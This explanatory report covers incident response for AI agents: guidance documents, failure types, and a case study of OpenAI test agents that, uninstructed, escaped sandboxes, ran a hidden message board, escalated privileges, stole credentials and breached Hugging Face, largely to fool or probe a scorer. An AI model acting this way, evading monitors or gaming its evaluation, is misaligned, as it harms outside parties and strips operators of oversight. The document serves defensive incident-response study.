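# Incident response for AI agents: unauthorised actions, trajectory deviations, privilege escalation and multi-agent accountability

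## What is an incident response playbook, and why do AI agents strain it?

Incident response is the work of noticing a problem in an organisation's computer systems, stopping it from spreading, repairing the damage and learning enough to prevent a repeat. Many organisations plan part of this work in advance by writing playbooks. Each playbook is a procedure for one kind of incident, such as a stolen password or an outbreak of malicious software. It specifies when to start the procedure, what decisions responders face, what actions they take, who is responsible for each action and when the case can be closed.

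An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it use tools and take many steps towards a goal, such as fixing a program or paying a batch of invoices. Its operator is the organisation that runs it and sets its task, permissions and limits. An agent can delete files, send messages and move money, so it can cause an incident even when its credentials are valid and there is no attacker. Most existing playbooks are designed for incidents caused by an intruder, malware or a software fault.

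### How incident response works

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published as SP 800-61 Revision 3. It defines an "event" as anything observable that involves computing equipment, such as a login attempt. It defines an "incident" much more narrowly, following a US statute, as an occurrence that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a computer system "without lawful authority", or one that breaks or threatens to break the law, security policy or rules of acceptable use. The part about policy is broad enough to cover an agent that misbehaves with no attacker behind it, but all seven of the guide's examples involve an attacker.

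The previous edition, from 2012, described incident response as a cycle of preparation, detection, containment, recovery and a review afterwards. Incidents were fairly rare then, and a separate team could usually resolve one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so Revision 3 spreads the work over six continuing functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, in which the organisation sets policy, learns its risks and puts safeguards in place. Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response itself. The organisation applies lessons to all six functions as soon as it learns them.

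During detection, staff and software watch for anomalies and decide whether what they find meets the organisation's criteria for an incident. The response starts with triage, in which handlers check whether the incident is real and estimate how severe and urgent it is. They then contain the incident by stopping ongoing harm and preventing its spread. Eradication removes the cause so that the incident does not recur, for example by deleting malware or fixing the vulnerability that let it in. During recovery, the team restores systems from clean backups, checks that they work and writes an after-action report.

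Nelson and colleagues suggest putting one person in charge of each incident. Google calls this person the incident commander, a role it adapted from a system firefighters set up in 1968 to manage wildfires. According to Google's *Incident Response*, whoever declares the incident normally takes command, an operations lead works on the fix, and a communications lead keeps everybody else informed. Lawyers, press officers and the owners of the affected systems may join them, and senior managers may reserve the decision to shut down a critical service.

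Google also advises declaring incidents early, and gives an example of its own from 2017. On 22 May, a developer noticed odd traffic from the company's home speakers, and the team treated it as an ordinary bug. On the weekend of 3 June, half of users' requests failed. The team stopped the symptoms three times before it found the cause, which illustrates how containment can succeed before eradication begins.

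### A playbook for a stolen password

Nobody can write a detailed procedure for every possible incident, so Nelson and colleagues recommend starting with the common ones. A stolen employee password is one of the most common. The playbook below draws on two procedures published by Microsoft, *Token theft playbook* and *Responding to a compromised email account*. The owners are examples, since each organisation assigns its own.

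| Part of the playbook | Stolen employee password |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The employee reports something odd, the sign-in logs show an unexpected place or device, or an automatic detector raises an alert |
| Decision | Did the employee do this? If not, declare an incident and judge its severity |
| Actions | Disable the account; end all open sessions; remove any login devices, applications, administrator roles and mail-forwarding rules that the intruder added; read the logs from just before the first suspicious activity |
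| Owners | An incident lead coordinates, an administrator works on the account, and the employee identifies which activity was genuine |
| Closing | The investigation is over, the employee has a new password and a working account, and the lead has filed a report |

These steps are designed to keep out a person who should not have access and will try to get back in. Ending open sessions is a separate step because the intruder may already be logged in. A forwarding rule could keep leaking mail after the password changes. Microsoft warns administrators not to email the new password to the employee, because the intruder might be reading the mailbox.

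### The parts of an agent

An agent has no comparable outsider built into it. Its central part is the model, which takes in text and produces text. The surrounding software gives the model a task and a list of tools, which are programs for jobs such as searching the web, querying a database or sending mail. When the model outputs a request to use a tool, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This loop continues until the model gives a final answer or the software reaches a limit. Many agents also have a memory, where they store notes for later steps or tasks.

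An agent's tools need credentials, the accounts and digital keys that give them access to other systems. An agent may hold many credentials, including tokens that let one service act on behalf of another. Saul (2026), who runs the incident response team for Amazon Web Services customers, advises organisations to catalogue them all before an incident.

An agent's trajectory is the ordered record of its inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results during a task. Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier. It reads the request, looks the supplier up, finds two entries with different bank details, picks the older one and calls the payment tool. The bank's log shows only a valid payment. Only the trajectory shows that the agent chose between two entries and what information it had at the time.

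Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on an attacked agent should contain. They argue that a failure of an ordinary AI system may involve only one input and one output, while an agent's incident unfolds over a sequence of steps. Their description of an agent therefore includes its memory state, tool versions and any messages it exchanged with other agents. An agent combines tools and data while it runs, so the combination that caused the incident may never have occurred in testing.

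In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an invoice, to redirect the agent. The model receives both this material and the operator's instructions as text, so it may follow a command in an invoice as though it came from the operator. The attacker needs no password or direct control over the agent.

### Where the password playbook fails

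An agent that prepares supplier payments for a manager to approve might one morning send forty payments without waiting for approval. The general NIST cycle still fits this event reasonably well, but problems arise with the specific steps in the password playbook.

The playbook's triggers do not fire, because the agent signed in with its own valid credentials from its usual server, and the payment system accepted each request because the account had the right to make it. The playbook's main decision does not help either. In a password case, an employee who says "that wasn't me" has more or less settled the question. Here everyone agrees that the agent made the payments, and the dispute is over whether anybody had allowed it to.

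Disabling the account stops the payments but may disrupt other work that depends on it. Saul recommends deciding beforehand what a team can isolate without breaking the live service, and what harm doing nothing would cause. The playbook's remaining actions don't help, because they involve looking for things an intruder left behind, and there was no intruder. The cause might be an ambiguous instruction, an outdated note in memory, a payment tool that should have required the manager's approval, or a tendency of the model itself. If the administrator only restores the account, as the password playbook prescribes, the same agent resumes the same work with the cause unfixed.

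Pustozerova and colleagues describe conventional security reporting as assuming a malicious actor and a harmed operator. An agent can also break the second assumption, because it may harm someone other than its operator. A readiness checklist from SANS, a security training organisation, includes the question of whether a company's response plan covers a vendor's internal test that breaches the company's own systems. In that case, the people who can switch the agent off work for another firm, so the "owners" line of the company's playbook needs their telephone number.

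Responders also like to reproduce a fault before they declare it fixed, which is harder with agents because the same request can lead to different behaviour. A language model usually chooses each piece of text by a weighted random draw, and the web pages and databases it consults change between runs. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, cites this "nondeterministic nature" as one reason why agents call for more than established security practice. If an agent fails in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. An unfixed fault that appears in one run out of a hundred will therefore be missed by twenty test runs about 82% of the time. It takes about 300 runs to bring that chance below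 5%.

AI agents can also act faster than people can respond. In another outage that Google describes, an alert reached the engineer on duty at 6:41 a.m. She confirmed that the problem affected real users and declared an incident at 7:06, which is fast for a person. An agent that makes one tool call every five seconds would make 300 calls in those 25 minutes. Closer monitoring is of limited help because, as Pustozerova and colleagues point out, people cannot observe or interpret the important changes inside most AI systems in real time.

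Automatic containment is the obvious answer, and Nelson and colleagues already suggest letting software quarantine malware or halt an infected program by itself. Malware has no business on a company's machines, so the main risk is quarantining something harmless by mistake. But a payment agent is supposed to make payments, so somebody has to decide in advance which payments, or how many in a row, justify stopping it.

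### Four kinds of failure

An unauthorised action is one that the operator or user did not allow, whether or not the agent's credentials permitted it. The forty payments are an example, as is a single refund sent by a customer-service agent that was told only to draft refunds for a colleague to send.

A trajectory deviation occurs when an agent's sequence of steps departs from the intended task or procedure. This can happen even if the agent had permission for every step. For example, suppose a manager asks an agent why a monthly report was late. The agent reads the project schedule, the team's calendars and their messages, then compiles a file on one employee's working hours. It had permission to open each of those sources, and an alarm that checks one action at a time would not go off.

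Privilege escalation means gaining access or authority beyond what the operator granted for the task. Security staff have long used the term for an intruder moving from an ordinary account to an administrator's. An agent with permission to read one database might find an administrator's key in a settings file and use it to change records. The agent has then both escalated its privileges and taken unauthorised actions, so responders have to revoke the key and correct the records.

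Accountability fails when harm occurs and no single agent or person is clearly responsible for it. For example, an orchestrator (an agent or program that assigns work to other agents) might have one agent summarise invoices, a second approve them and a third pay them, with each agent set up by a different employee. The summary omits a note that the company disputes one of the bills, so the second agent approves it and the third pays it. To find out what happened, investigators must follow the delegation chain, the line of people and agents through which the task and the authority to do it passed.

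### Control incidents and near-misses

Since October 2026, some of these events have had an official name in the United States, "SI control incident". The joint document from NIST, NSA and CISA that defines the term also contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. SI stands for "super intelligence", which current US documents use instead of AI. The change comes from an executive order of 29 September 2026, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies still write AI.

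A control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These safeguards may be explicit or implicit, and they are meant to set the limits of the task or keep it under human oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any hostile party directed the agent to take it. The incident can occur during development, testing or ordinary use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the organisation. It is less clear how large an action must be to count as "significant". The agencies leave severity scores to future work and ask organisations to set their own criteria, so one company might log a single uninstructed refund as a control incident and another might ignore it.

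A near-miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, an agent might try to reach a system outside its task and be stopped by a network block. The operator then learns that only a single barrier prevented access.

In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the problem, whereas in a cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without being told to. Other control incidents fall outside computer security. The document's examples include agents that move physical machinery, contact outsiders or carry out financial transactions without authorisation.

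The exclusion of attackers follows from the word "uninstructed". An agent that obeys a prompt injection has been instructed, though by an attacker. The same holds for a model in which an attacker has planted a backdoor. The agencies do not elaborate, but there is a practical case for excluding attacks, because they leave an adversary to trace and an entry point to close, and existing security practice is good at both. NIST had drawn a similar boundary earlier in the year. At a workshop in May, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, separated incidents in which AI is the object of an attack, such as prompt injection, from incidents in which AI is the subject and causes harm through misuse or malfunction. They planned separate guidance for each.

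The distinction is harder to apply during an incident. Even the agencies' own wording is inconsistent. In its press release, NSA (2026) described control incidents as significant actions with real-world effects "outside of the user's intent", which also describes the actions of an agent under the influence of a prompt injection. The forty payments would look the same in the bank's records whether the agent had misread its instructions or obeyed text hidden in an invoice. Responders can tell which happened only by reading the trajectory, and they have to stop the payments first.

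## What happened when AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told the agents to do this. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI worked out four days later that its agents were responsible, although its staff had seen related behaviour in May.

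Hugging Face faced a break-in by an outsider, which ordinary playbooks handle fairly well, while OpenAI first saw the same incident as odd behaviour in a test. Most of the dates and times below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August 2026, and all times are in UTC.

### What OpenAI was testing

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to attack a target program and retrieve a piece of hidden data, called a flag, as proof of success. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the instructions required each agent to use one specified weakness, and an agent would fail if it got the flag another way. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood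 Research, an AI safety group.

OpenAI switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking in its products to measure the most the models could do. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct access to the internet. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them download it from an internal package store, JFrog's Artifactory. Many agents used the same credentials for the store, so it connected agents that OpenAI intended to keep apart.

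Many of the tasks also seem to have been impossible. OpenAI's tests contain 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Those 198 make up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. The agents rarely gave up, so when they could not succeed by the permitted method, they kept trying other methods.

### Warnings in May and June

Agents had begun to stray from their intended behaviour two months before the intrusion. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent needed files from the internet that it could not reach, so it tried to get out through the package store. It failed, but it was able to write a file there. On 12 May, an agent missing a different file left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this and added their own, using the store as a message board.

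This was a trajectory deviation. The agents wrote their notes with credentials that OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any flaw. Soon after, on 26 May, agents used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. The same day, agents in an unrelated run found login tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed and used them to create pages on the site. Around then, an internal team at OpenAI noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access.

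On 26 June agents escalated their privileges by giving themselves administrator rights over the store. The next day a security tool raised an alert because agents were scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the store to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The playbook had worked up to this point, with a prompt alert and a largely correct diagnosis, but the on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

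OpenAI does not explain that advice. One possible reason is that a hacking test produces traffic that looks like hacking, so tracing the alert to ExploitGym may have reassured responders. But they still had to decide whether the test should have included this activity.

Late on 4 July the agents' heavy use knocked the store offline. This time responders found that agents had taken it over. The responders shut it down, preserved its contents and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July they had rebuilt it, blocked the flaw and told JFrog, and on 7 July the tests resumed.

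This would have been a competent response to a human intruder, though containment came eight days after the first alert. Eradication was incomplete because the team removed the flaw but left the impossible tasks, the persistent model and the shared store in place. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July. The company's responders had known about the message board on 27 June, but the leaders of incident response still did not know about it, or understand its significance, when they approved the repairs.

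### The intrusion and Hugging Face's response

Agents set up a new message board in the rebuilt store on 8 July. Wijk and colleagues found that by 13 July about 1,200 of them had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The attack started on 10 July, when an agent found 14 working logins belonging to Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Hugging Face's systems accepted these logins, but neither OpenAI nor the account holders had allowed the agents to use them, so each use was an unauthorised action. On 11 July agents combined the logins with flaws in Hugging Face's software to get into its production servers. They went from access to a single server to administrator access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. They eventually ran code on 41 servers, took credentials for internal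 services, copied four private code repositories and read a limited amount of internal data.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its monitoring system uses a language model to sort real warnings from routine noise, and a combination of warnings revealed the intrusion, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The intruders had moved through its systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a severe one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

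On 13 July Hugging Face cut off the agents' access. It also contacted Modal, a cloud provider, which shut the agents out of a customer's hacked sandbox that they had been using as a base. Hugging Face then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the matter to law enforcement. These standard incident response steps worked even though nobody at the company knew whose agents these were. Revoking credentials is as effective against an agent as against a person. One agent misread the resulting error message as a sign that the server was overloaded and decided to wait.

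Hugging Face had some luck, because a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment at about 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them but could not establish what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents later, so nobody knows how well its containment would have held against all of them.

Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to analyse its record of more than 17,000 actions by the intruders. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. Ordinary incident response playbooks don't cover this problem. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to have a model they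 can run themselves ready before an incident.

### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the announcement, as a customer who wanted to know whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. Ordinary playbooks cover a breach at a supplier, but they have no step for a company to check whether its own software carried out the attack.

The answer came from a separate incident. At 12:03 on 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual account activity connected with the package store. Agents running on a different unreleased model had found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store. They used these to regain administrator access and then moved into OpenAI's research systems. In a later statement, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #195*, OpenAI attributes part of that day's activity to five agents. Building on other agents' work,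 these five ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

A different model was now using what the earlier agents had left behind, so withdrawing the first model would not have prevented this. The password playbook's search for what an intruder has left behind would have been the right procedure here.

Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. They also took control of an underlying server and created a new administrator account.

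In the early hours of 20 July, OpenAI's team deleted 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. It found Hugging Face credentials among the files it had preserved and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its break-in, and had found the address of OpenAI's package store while investigating. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI discovered its part in the attack through its request to Hugging Face.

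OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym completely and removed the package store from the research environment. By 23 July staff reported having shut down everything running on the research model's family, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down another version that was still running. The nearest equivalent to these shutdowns in the password playbook is disabling an account, but accounts are usually listed in one place, whereas OpenAI apparently had no complete list of where this model was running. It has since begun building tools to find and halt evaluations across the company.

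### What the companies disclosed

OpenAI disclosed its models' role in the breach on 21 July, one day after discovering it. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that day that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A week later, Hugging Face published a detailed technical timeline, and OpenAI said its agents had also breached four other services. When reporters asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether there might be more, he answered, "There could be, yeah" (Fortune, 2026).

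The earlier warnings took longer to become public. OpenAI described the May message board at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, and its 26 August report disclosed the 27 June alert and the decision to let the test continue. These disclosures changed how outsiders saw the case. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on the missed signals. The security research firm IANS went further, titling its analysis *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026).

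That description seems fair for the events before 8 July. OpenAI replies in part that its current monitoring system, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This may well be true, but OpenAI refined its methods by studying this incident, so detecting it in hindsight is an easy test. The company had also received a real alert two weeks before the breach, and the people who read it let the run continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, and this new rule may matter more than the monitor.

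### Why the agents did it

The METR and Redwood investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices with a copy of the message board and about 1,300 trajectories, including each agent's written reasoning. To see whether anything important was missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity.

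Many trajectories were millions of tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes), far too long for the three investigators to read, so they had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. To study motive, these agents read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack on the morning of 11 July, during the hour when the most agents joined. They tagged every reason each attacker gave for joining.

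| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

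The analysis also assigned each agent one main reason. For about 60% of the agents, that reason was to understand the scorer, the program that would mark their work, and for about 30% it was to find solutions or records of other attempts.

Events on the message board support this ranking. Within hours of setting it up, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They had also read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded from it that a scorer would read their trajectories and reject any flag obtained by the wrong method. Hundreds of agents spent the following days looking for ways to fool this scorer, and many hoped that Hugging Face held code or records that would show how it worked. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had never switched on such a check. If so, the agents attacked Hugging Face to get around a check that was not running, and could have passed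 by submitting the flags they already had.

OpenAI's account instead emphasises the agents' attempts to find or steal solutions. The two accounts overlap, since most agents gave both reasons, but they require different fixes. Keeping solutions out of reach would address the theft of answers, but it would do little about agents that already have the answers and are trying to make cheating look legitimate. To address that, OpenAI would have to remove the impossible tasks and train its models not to game their scores, which it says it is working on.

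The figures on motive may be unreliable for several reasons. The investigators had no time to check the tags in detail, and they found it hard to separate the agents' two main motives. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and as an analyst it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. At least 7% of the trajectories contained tool calls that agents had falsified as an experiment, although the ones the investigators found were small and easy to spot. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out some of what drives its behaviour.

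OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text. The events of 19 July and the quality of OpenAI's response were out of scope. The investigation is therefore strong evidence of what the agents did and wrote between 7 and 13 July, but it cannot confirm OpenAI's account of its own conduct.

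### Who was responsible?

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the trajectories found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Some agents treated the message board as the authority instead. One asked the board for permission to email a researcher about a private dataset, but dropped the idea when another agent objected.

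The delegation chain is very hard to follow. One agent sent roughly a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. Yet that agent did not lead the attack on Hugging Face. Another agent suggested looking for credentials, a second found them and later discovered a way in, and a third broke in further and began assigning work to the rest. OpenAI had not authorised any of them to give the others orders.

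Responsibility was also unclear among OpenAI's staff. Different people ran the tests, saw the message board in May, assessed the alert in June and approved the restart in July. OpenAI now plans to specify which teams must join the response to a misbehaving model and who may decide to pause a run, isolate a system or notify an affected company.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, seeking to hold the company as a whole responsible for the attack and alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). In August, OpenAI had attributed the behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" and pointed out that the agents had used previously unknown flaws. It also conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

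OpenAI can reasonably argue that it could not have predicted the agents' route, because the flaws were unknown. It has a weaker case that it could not have expected agents to look for one, because by the end of June staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission and use the package store to get at other systems. But OpenAI describes this as the first known case of a group of agents mounting an attack without authorisation, and it pieced together much of the earlier activity only afterwards. Whether the attack was foreseeable may depend on how much its staff had understood by 7 July, when the tests resumed.

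## What does published guidance already say about incidents caused by agents?

Three guides to AI incidents and risks were already public when OpenAI's on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue on 27 June, and a fourth followed in October. Together they name all four kinds of agent failure, but the only playbooks they provide are for attacks. An organisation whose agent misbehaves without an attacker can borrow a structure and many measures from them, but has to write most of the procedure itself.

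The oldest of the four is the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). The coalition is an industry initiative, and the editors came from companies such as Cisco, IBM and Microsoft. They wrote for security chiefs, engineers, incident responders and compliance staff. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) published a more conceptual guide, *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response*, in January 2026. AI-IRS stands for "AI Incident Response System". The guide is for executives, security teams and policymakers, and for small companies where the same person looks after both security and AI.

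In May, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. NCSC-NZ (2026), the New Zealand agency, says it is meant to help organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents. The October document from NIST, NSA and CISA is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents.

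### An attack playbook without an attacker

The Coalition for Secure AI sorts incidents into five groups: data, models, deployment, infrastructure and user interaction. Most entries describe attackers' actions. Only one line covers agents that take unexpected actions, under the label "Rogue Agentic AI". Its example is an assistant that closes a curtain because a user wrote "thanks".

The coalition's six sample playbooks cover poisoned training data, prompt injection, two attacks on an agent's memory, poisoned reference material and the abuse of cloud credentials. They use CACAO, a standard format for playbooks that software can run, so each step and branch is explicit.

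The prompt injection playbook begins by scanning the user's input, the documents the agent has retrieved and the agent's configuration for known attack text. If the scan finds none, the playbook ends. If it finds attack text in the user's input, the playbook suspends the session for human review. If the text is in a retrieved document, the playbook filters or removes the document. If it is in the agent's configuration, the playbook takes the agent offline. The playbook then alerts the security team and logs the incident.

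Suppose a company ran this playbook on the payment agent that sent forty payments without waiting for approval. If the agent had misread its instructions, or an attacker had used wording that the scanner did not recognise, the scan would find nothing and the playbook would end while the agent kept sending payments. One fix is for responders to check whether the agent is causing harm before they check whether anyone attacked it.

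The coalition's general advice is more useful here because much of it applies even when there is no attacker. It recommends containing a model with memory by resetting the memory and isolating the session. For an agent, it recommends disabling its tools, tightening its authorisation and checking that it has only the access its task needs (least privilege). It makes the incident commander accountable for the decision to take a model offline, with an engineer carrying it out and lawyers advising. The coalition also tells organisations to write playbooks for the "misuse of agents", but does not include an example playbook.

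### Seeing what an agent does and being able to stop it

Japan AISI defines an AI incident as one in which a system's behaviour departs unexpectedly from ethical norms or safety standards, by more than society or the organisation will tolerate. This definition does not require an attacker. AISI adds that staff often detect such an event as an ordinary cybersecurity incident and only later trace it to AI.

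It judges an organisation's readiness by two criteria. Observability is the extent to which staff can monitor, in real time, the basis for a system's decisions, its internal state and the flow of data through it. Controllability is the degree to which they can limit the effects of its autonomous behaviour. The two criteria give four combinations:

- **Neither:** AISI calls this the "unmanaged situation", and it is the most dangerous.
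- **Observability alone:** staff can recognise a problem but cannot intervene.
- **Controllability alone:** staff can intervene but cannot find the cause, so they tend to shut down too much.
- **Both:** staff can contain the problem quickly and keep unaffected work going.

AISI illustrates the difference with an invented company whose planning agent reads a report containing hidden instructions and ships goods at night. In the bad version, staff notice only after the goods have left. The model's developer insists that the model is normal, the provider blames an "unexpected command", and nobody can establish the cause. In the good version, software finds the abnormal command in the agent's logs and blocks the shipment, while the rest of the company's operations continue. To make this possible, AISI wants operators to be able to switch off each external service, module and memory write separately.

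The events at OpenAI show a gap in this scheme. On 27 June, responders largely understood what the agents were doing and could apparently have stopped the run, which was close to the ideal position by AISI's criteria, yet the run continued. Observability and controllability measure what an organisation can do, but a playbook also has to specify who must decide and by when. OpenAI's later 30-minute rule for serious alerts fills this gap.

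In the longer term, AISI proposes an "AI as an Incident Judge", a system that infers the cause of an incident and picks the smallest containment that will work. The judge could act quickly, but it is also a target, as OpenAI's monitoring tool was in July. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that attackers may target AI tools used in investigations. AISI also calls for a separate control interface, with higher privileges, that keeps working during an anomaly. An organisation would be wise to build this interface before the judge.

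None of this guidance sets out a procedure. AISI leaves implementation guides and step-by-step instructions to later documents, and a Japan AISI summary warns that the book is not a list of best practices.

### The ten practices of October 2026

The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA had more incidents to learn from. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that their document followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others disclosed that models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. The agencies arrange their ten practices in five stages. The last column of the table below adds a relevant event from the OpenAI case for each stage.

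| Stage | Practices | Related event at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Build the readiness of the organisation and its staff | Many agents shared credentials for one package store |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Agents read credentials for the monitoring tool |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence. 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | The run continued after the alert of 27 June |
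| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume | Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly | OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials on 20 July |

The list puts evidence before shutdown, but the numbering doesn't set the order of a response, because the agencies want organisations to apply the practices continuously. If an agent is sending payments during an incident, staff should stop it before they copy its logs.

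The first practice contains ten measures. Some are ordinary security, such as least privilege and a strict list of the network addresses an agent may reach. Others are specific to agents, such as giving each agent instructions that state the limits of its task, restricting communication between agents to intended channels, and discarding infrastructure after one use. Operators should also look for places where an agent could leave something for later use, such as a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). OpenAI's package store would have failed on several of these points.

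Another measure is to design controls on the expectation that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Companies usually assume that their own software may fail, but not that it will search for a way round a barrier. An operator following this advice would plan for unknown flaws, which weakens the defence that a particular flaw was unknown.

The closest thing to a playbook is a recommendation that organisations write a "control policy", with intended responses to defined scenarios and software to enforce them automatically. The agencies leave each organisation to define the scenarios. Under the second practice, organisations set criteria and severity scores for incidents and near-misses, run drills and bring in independent auditors.

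Johnson reports that the agencies also recommend policies on when to take a model or a test offline, and want executives more closely involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. The agencies caution against relying only on AI systems to monitor and restrain other AI systems. But METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading companies rely almost entirely on AI to watch their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read.

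The agencies exclude actions caused by prompt injection from their definition of a control incident, whereas the coalition's playbooks are almost entirely about attacks. The two documents therefore complement each other in principle, but a responder may not know at first which one applies. A company that adopts both needs a common first step that works whatever the cause.

### What the guides call the four failures

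The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) comes closest to naming all four of this report's topics. It sorts the risks of agents into five groups: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. Structural risks arise from the connections between components. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, highlights the guidance's warning that unexpected behaviour in one component can spread through later steps to the whole system.

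Most of the agencies' advice concerns prevention. CISA's (2026) main recommendations include limits on autonomy, strong identity management, continuous monitoring and regular security assessments. On incidents, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre tells organisations to make sure their response plans cover "agentic AI failures, misuse and loss of control", in a summary reprinted by New Business. This advice is sound but leaves out what the plans should contain.

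Responders can also classify incidents using labels from two catalogues of risks: the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* from OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, and Microsoft's taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems. Both are more useful for designing and testing agents than for running a response.

In the table, "procedure" means steps for responders to carry out, "outline" means stages without detailed steps for that failure, and "mention" means a name, an example or preventive advice.

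| Document | Unauthorised action | Trajectory deviation | Privilege escalation | Unclear accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition for Secure AI | Mention; procedure only for attacks | Mention, in advice on logging agents' steps | Procedure, for attackers' abuse of credentials | Mention, in a division of duties between providers and users |
| Japan AISI | Mention, in the shipping example | Mention, as decisions that depart from the objective | Nothing | Mention, in examples where suppliers blame each other |
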